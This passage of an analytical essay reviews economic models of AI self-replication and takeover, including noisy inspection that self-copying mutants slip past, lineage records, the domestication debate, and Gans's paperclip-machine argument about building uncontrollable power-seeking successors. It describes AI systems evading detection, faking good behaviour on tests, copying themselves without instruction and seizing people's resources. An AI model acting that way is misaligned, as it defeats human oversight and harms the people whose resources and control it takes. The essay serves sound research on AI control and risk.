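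This follows from the definition of equilibrium, in which buyers are certain that every machine on sale is efficient. A sensible inspector would not assume that. A regulator could order buyers to destroy every machine with a reading above 1.095, even though efficient machines can produce readings up to 1.1. With triangular errors and *a* at 0.1, the population of mutants that make 1.01 copies would then shrink by 0.1 percent per generation. The type that spreads fastest would make 1.005 copies and lose 0.5 percent of them to the regulator, so it would just replace itself. In the example, people would get 99.5 units of goods instead of 100. With bell-shaped errors and a standard deviation of 0.05, they would get about 98 under a similar rule.

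So under a rule like this, near-perfect transparency is worth nearly as much as perfect transparency, and the loss shrinks as the readings improve. The collapse in Ely and Szentes's third case comes from combining a slightly imperfect signal with buyers who act only on proof.

Buyers won't adopt the rule on their own. While mutants are rare, almost every machine with a reading between 1.095 and 1.1 is efficient, so any one buyer would rather use such a machine than destroy it. The regulator has to commit to the rule, as the principal in Chen and colleagues' model has to commit to a passing score.

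The rule also assumes that a mutation can't affect the reading. Suppose a mutant makes 1.01 copies but its readings come out 0.01 too low. Its reading falls below the limit almost every time, and it grows by 0.9 percent per generation. Biologists see the same thing with antibiotics and pesticides. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute whose researchers study evolution in AI, any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape.

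### Records of a lineage

The buyer in the model sees one reading from one generation, but a mutation that is invisible in one reading may be obvious in the family history. With triangular errors and *a* at 0.1, the average of 150 readings for a mutant that makes 1.01 copies would be about three standard deviations above the average expected for an efficient machine. Over 150 generations, the mutant's line could have grown at most four- or fivefold.

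Following a single line of descent works badly for smaller mutations. A machine that makes 1.001 copies takes 15,000 generations to stand out this way, by which time its numbers could have grown three-million-fold. Pooling the readings of every machine in the family works much better. The same mutant, starting from one machine, would have produced 15,000 readings by the time it had about 16 living descendants.

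*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes rules that would make such checks possible. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, model merges and reward models, and run only signed versions that they can revoke. Regulators would assess whether a system can "become a lineage", as well as how capable it is. The paper is a short letter without a model or data, but its proposal addresses the weak point in Ely and Szentes's market. The records would expose a family that copies too much, and revocation would remove the whole family at once.

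### Copying, repair and liability

Ely and Szentes assume that a machine copies its software exactly. A mutant would spread more slowly if some of its copies reverted to the efficient type. In the main example, its guaranteed growth factor of 1.00495 would fall below 1 if even one copy in 200 failed to inherit the mutation. So the mutation has to arise through an error and then be copied almost perfectly for hundreds of generations.

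Software can meet that condition, since computers copy files far more accurately than cells copy DNA. But the same accuracy makes errors easy to catch. Ely and Szentes say that people may be unable to predict what a machine will do even if they have its code. Even so, people could compare the code with an approved original and reject any copy that differs, without understanding either one. Accidental mutations would not spread far in a market that made this check.

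Deliberate changes are harder to deal with. An update that everyone wants because it makes a machine faster might also make it copy itself slightly more. Comparing files wouldn't reveal this, because the new version is supposed to be different. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation in AI will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes, and point out that evolutionary arguments about AI haven't answered this question.

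Firms in the model can't repair anything either. If they could reinstall the original software on a random 1 percent of machines in each generation, a mutant that made 1.01 copies would stop spreading, even if nobody could tell which machines were mutants. Reinstalling it on all of them would remove every mutation at once. To reinstall the software, someone would have to keep a clean copy and be able to install it without relying on the machines themselves.

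Holding firms liable for the harm their machines' descendants cause would do less. In this model, a firm chooses only how much electricity to use, and it can't tell a mutant from an efficient machine when it makes that choice. Liability would help only if firms could also inspect machines, repair them or choose between suppliers.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggested letting people offer the machines a range of contracts instead of only destroying the mutants they detect. But contracts can't influence the machines in this model, because each one copies itself a fixed number of times whatever it gets in return. The suggestion makes sense for machines that respond to rewards, or for ones that can foresee the consequences of copying, like those the economist Joshua Gans studies.

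According to the same post, rising costs should make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The model already includes rising costs, since the electricity supply is fixed and 300 machines produce only 1.5 times as much as 100. Those costs eventually stop the copying, but only when there is nothing left for people.

### Domesticated machines

Ely and Szentes's market is one case of a broader argument that natural selection will make AI dangerous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases the argument on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection, which are that individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates. It argues that AI systems meet all three and that selection often favours selfish traits. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who developed this argument, concluded that competition between companies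 would favour AI systems that look after themselves at people's expense.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but think that meeting them proves very little, since dogs and wheat do too. When people decide which animals breed, selection favours the traits people want, which may include docility. They argue that even a fiercely competitive market in AI needn't favour selfish systems, because customers don't want them.

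They also say that AI development differs from evolution in the wild because engineers can foresee some effects of a change, borrow improvements from rival systems, and replace a design completely instead of adjusting it. Complete replacement would hinder Ely and Szentes's mutant, which needs many undisturbed generations to spread. Its guaranteed growth factor of 1.00495 per generation amounts to only 10 percent growth over 20 generations. If engineers replaced the software from scratch every 20 generations, a mutant that began as one machine in a million would rarely become much more common. Replacement offers less protection if the old machines help design the new ones and pass on the tendency to copy.

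The model allows a reply to the comparison with domestication. Its machines are already domesticated, in that people control the electricity, firms decide which machines to run, and nobody wants one that copies too much. The mutants spread anyway because the people selecting the machines can't see how much each one copies. A dog breeder notices when a dog bites, but a firm that buys a machine making 1.01 copies gets a reading that looks like all the others.

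Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make a similar point without a model. They argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

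Ely and Szentes's model shows that judging by outward behaviour is enough if the trait is easy to observe. It can also be enough with noisy observations if the breeder culls any animal it suspects or tracks ancestry. The firms in the model do neither, so their failure isn't good evidence that careful breeders would fail. It does show that wanting docile machines and being able to unplug the others doesn't guarantee that a firm will get docile ones.

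Müller and colleagues have objected that the comparison with domestication presumes central control, while anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has released it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that breeding doesn't require central control, since thousands of people acting separately produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Varied preferences among the people selecting AI systems also make it less likely that all the systems will develop the same selfish trait.

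Differences in buyers' tastes don't help in Ely and Szentes's market, because buyers can't act on a preference about something they can't observe. Separate ownership also makes the regulator's rule harder to apply. A single owner would be willing to destroy half a percent of good machines to protect the rest, but each of many small owners would prefer that the others do it.

Müller and colleagues also worry that people will select AI for intelligence, which never happened with cows or corn and could close the intelligence gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have improved for decades and now far outplay any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program doesn't help to build its successors or decide how many there will be. Ely and Szentes's model shows that control can fail without any increase in intelligence. Its mutants aren't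 intelligent, so it doesn't settle whether intelligence makes control harder.

Nobody has yet measured anything like *h* or *a* for real AI systems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists how competition shapes the agents that firms train and deploy among the important open questions for economists. Boudry thinks that selection currently works in people's favour, because developers retrain models that appear deceptive. He also examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, and found that its agents are selected to produce offspring mainly by their results on coding tests that people set. Müller and colleagues had described the system as edging towards uncontrolled evolution.

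Such tests have the same limitation as the readings in the model. If an agent scored as well as its rivals but spread a little more, a coding test wouldn't reveal the difference.

Both sides agree about what would happen if machines reproduced without any human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and consider it a grave danger, though Boudry expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do it.

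A machine running on stolen computers would be outside Ely and Szentes's market. Even in the transparent case, machines that copy themselves too much die out only because someone has to pay for their electricity and decides not to, so even perfect knowledge of a machine's type doesn't help a principal who can't cut off its power.

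## A machine that will not build a stronger one

The machines in Ely and Szentes's market copy themselves without considering what the copies will do. A machine that could foresee the consequences might decide not to create a successor. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual expectation that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

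Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, disputes this for one kind of improvement, gaining the power to take things from people. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them and fights anyone who tries to stop it. Gans argues that to become powerful enough to do this, the machine might have to build a stronger one, which it could no more control than people could control the first. Gans first posted the paper in 2017, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2026.

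### Power instead of prices

In most economic models, people trade only when both sides gain. Gans needs a model in which the strong can take from the weak, so he adapts one from *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007). Its agents have a known ranking by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without giving anything up. An equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent wants to take what a weaker agent holds. An equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses first, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on.

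This outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, because no other division would help one agent without hurting another. One of Piccione and Rubinstein's aims was to expose the rhetoric in economic theory. Their result shows that a standard argument for markets applies equally well to robbery.

Weaker agents get something in the jungle only because there is a limit to how much each agent can consume. Without that limit, the strongest agent takes everything. So if a paperclip machine is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, people end up with nothing. This outcome is also efficient, because giving any resources back would mean fewer paperclips.

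A new machine has no strength, so Gans lets it buy strength with resources. Let *f*(*s*) be the resources held by people of strength *s*, which runs from 0 to 1, and let *c*(*s*) be the cost of reaching that strength. The machine will take everything if

*f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*,

which means that each extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs. The first step must also cost almost nothing, because the machine has to rob the weakest people to pay for the strength to rob the next weakest.

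Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly across the range of strengths, and reaching strength *s* requires 40*s*² units. A machine that reaches a strength of 0.5 takes 50 units, uses 10 and has 40 left for paperclips. At full strength it takes all 100, uses 40 and has 60 left, so it continues to full strength. If reaching strength *s* requires 80*s*² units instead, the machine stops at 0.625 with 31.25 units left for paperclips, and the strongest three-eighths of people keep their resources.

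### The order of moves

In that example the machine can strengthen itself. Gans then adds two assumptions: an AI can improve only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. The game now runs as follows:

1. A person switches on the paperclip machine, which has no strength.
2. The paperclip machine decides whether to switch on a power machine.
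3. If it does, the power machine builds up strength by taking resources from anyone weaker.
4. Strength settles who gets what, as in the jungle.

The power machine wants only power, so it spends everything it takes on more power and hands nothing back. Suppose the paperclip machine could otherwise earn 5 units by honest trade. Its options would be worth the following:

| What the paperclip machine does | Units for paperclips | Units left for people |
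|---|---|---|
| Trades | 5 | 95, plus the paperclips they bought |
| Builds a power machine it can't control | 0 | 0 |
| Builds a power machine it can control | 60 | 0 |
| Gains power itself | 60 | 0 |

Gans's assumptions rule out the last two rows, so the machine trades. He proves from them that a machine will switch on a power machine only if it is itself a power machine.

Gans defines a control problem by three conditions: the new agent has different goals from its creator, wants more than the creator and everyone weaker hold, and is stronger than the creator. None of these conditions requires the creator to be human. An off-switch wouldn't help the paperclip machine either. Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), Gans's blog post about the model, points out that the power machine could see the holder of its off-switch as a threat.

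The paperclip machine will still build research machines, for instance to find ways of turning wood into metal. These have no strength, so it can withhold resources from them, and they avoid building power machines for the same reason it does. All the machines then get their resources by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that people can't end up worse off. This conclusion requires the paperclip machine to have no power. Gans counts persuasion as a form of power in his column *AI and the paperclip problem*, so a machine that could talk people out of their property wouldn't meet this condition.

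### If the first machine can read the second

The paperclip machine doesn't build a stronger machine because it can't ensure that its successor would serve it. If it could see a power machine's goals and verify that the machine would hand over whatever it didn't need for gaining strength, the paperclip machine would build one and get 60 units instead of 5, and people would lose everything.

In the example, building a successor that is faithful with probability *p* is worth 60*p* on average, so the machine builds it when *p* is above 1/12, or about 8 percent. That is far below the 100 percent certainty of keeping control that Gans's blog post says the paperclip machine would need. If power would yield a million times as much as trade, a chance of just over one in a million would be enough.

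One reader of Gans's column made this objection and added that the machine has less reason to wait than a person. A researcher who isn't sure they have solved the control problem can leave it to others with similar values, but nobody other than the paperclip machine is going to build a paperclip maximiser.

The objection is strong against a machine that values every paperclip equally. If the machine's satisfaction grew only with the square root of its resources, it would need a 29 percent chance of success before it would build a successor. If it had no use for more than 5 units of resources, it would never build one. But Gans, following Bostrom, warns that even a machine asked for exactly a million paperclips might keep using resources to check its count.

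If the machine switches on a stronger successor, people lose everything whether or not the successor is faithful to the machine. People therefore care about how often the machine tries, while the machine cares about how often it succeeds. Suppose the machine makes one candidate successor and gets a reading of whether it is faithful before switching it on. The table shows the chance that the machine switches the candidate on and people lose everything.

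| Accuracy of the reading | 5% of candidates are faithful | 20% of candidates are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0% | 100% |
| 65% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 80% | 23% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 23% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% |

If 5 percent of candidates are faithful, the machine won't build a successor without a reading. A poor reading is then the most dangerous kind for people, because it gives the machine enough confidence to build a successor that is usually unfaithful. If 20 percent are faithful, the machine would build one even without a reading, and a good reading protects people by stopping most of the attempts.

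That protection disappears if the machine can discard a candidate and make another, which is usually easy with software. Sooner or later a candidate will pass, so any reading accurate enough to change the cautious machine's decision (above about 63 percent here) eventually leads to catastrophe. The machine's best defence against a bad successor is to test it, but a successor that recognised the test could fake good behaviour to pass, as a misaligned agent does in Chen and colleagues' model.

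Reading the successor's goals would help people less than it would help the paperclip machine, since both kinds of successor take everything. People need to see the paperclip machine's actions. It has no strength until the successor is running, so people who noticed the project before then could still unplug it.

### Can a machine pass on its goals?

The main dispute is over how easily a machine could make a faithful successor. Gans considers whether the paperclip machine could give the power machine the goal of fetching resources for paperclips. He replies that the power machine would have no reason to exist once it had finished. If it thought it might be needed again, it would stay switched on and might keep gathering power with resources that the paperclip machine wanted. This worry is reasonable for a power machine with a narrower goal, but it has less force against a successor whose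 own goal is to make paperclips. That successor would stop gathering power when using the resources directly would make more paperclips.

The same reader argued that a machine can copy the code for its own goal, which is much easier than turning human values into code. Another reader replied that this code might not be in a separate part that the machine could plug into something else.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) gives a fuller version of that reply. The copied code might credit each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, in which case the copy is a competitor. Even if both machines share a single score, training doesn't guarantee that the successor will care about it. Salib cites an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were scarce. The AI learned to value the keys themselves. When the researchers moved it somewhere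 with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though the extra ones were worthless.

A paperclip machine might likewise have learned to value bending metal, and a successor that preferred casting paperclips would be a disaster by its standards. To pass on its real goals, it would first have to find them among billions of internal numbers, and the difficulty of doing so is also one of the main obstacles to aligning AI with people. A method that let anyone read a model's goals would therefore help people choose safer machines, but it would also help a machine that had already escaped their scrutiny build a successor that shared its goals.

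Salib identifies two main assumptions in Gans's argument, that a machine needs a specialised second machine and that it cannot align it, and calls both strong. Salib's own argument covers self-improvement in general and depends on the order in which a machine becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger of doing so, and align the result with its present goals. In three of the six possible orders, the machine can align its successors before it recognises the danger, so it improves itself as far as it can without pausing. In the other three, it pauses until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks the machine will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last, because understanding a danger seems easier than building the dangerous thing, and much easier than making it safe.

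The pause would give people time, but it would end once the machine could make successors that share its goals. Critics of Salib's paper suspect that machines with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would reach this point first, so the restraint would be weakest where people need it most. Nobody has shown that simple goals are easier to pass on, and a goal that is simple to describe may still be hard to find inside a trained model.

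### Getting stronger without a successor

Gans says his paper can't settle whether a machine could rewrite itself while committing its future self to its present goals. If a machine could do this, the restraint would disappear. He defends the assumption that a machine needs a separate one to become stronger by appealing to specialisation, an idea that Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. But specialisation shows only that a separate machine is the better way to do this, while the proof requires it to be the only way. Suppose the paperclip machine can strengthen itself at twice the cost, 80*s*² instead of 40*s*². It would get 31.25 units for paperclips, still more than six times what it earns by trade.

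Salib thinks that self-modification carries the same danger for a machine as building a successor, because the retrained machine may have different goals. Keeping a backup wouldn't necessarily help, since a machine with new goals would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old ones. Other improvements put its goals at much less risk. Salib accepts that moving to faster hardware is relatively safe for the machine, but points out that people might notice it building a chip factory and that a much faster mind could develop new priorities. A machine could also add tools or make copies of itself. If improvements like these are enough for it to overpower people, it never faces the choice in Gans's model.

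*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that a superintelligence strong enough to control any machine it creates might still leave people something. The jungle model treats resources as fixed, but people also produce them. Suppose people produce 100 units a year if the machine takes half, but stop producing once it has taken everything. The machine then does better by taking half every year if it values next year's resources more than half as much as this year's.

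Thompson thinks the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the machine or flee to a rival one, and the machine is short-sighted. This assumes that the machine gets more from people's work than it could get by using their resources itself. Even then, people lose half of what they make, while in Gans's model they lose nothing.

### People who want a powerful machine

In his column, Gans says that the greater risk may be a person who deliberately builds a power-seeking AI. His result doesn't cover this case, because it explains only why a machine with a goal other than power would not build a stronger one.

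The builder would face the same control problem as the paperclip machine, but might underestimate it or have little to lose. Someone who owned 1 unit of resources and valued each extra unit equally would take the gamble if the chance of control were above 1 in 60.

The prospect of such a person also makes other machines more likely to build successors. Suppose the paperclip machine thinks somebody else has an even chance of building a power machine first and taking everything. Trading is then worth only 2.5 units to it on average, and the chance of success it needs before building its own falls from about 8 percent to about 4 percent. A machine with a 5 percent chance of making a faithful successor would now build one instead of holding back.
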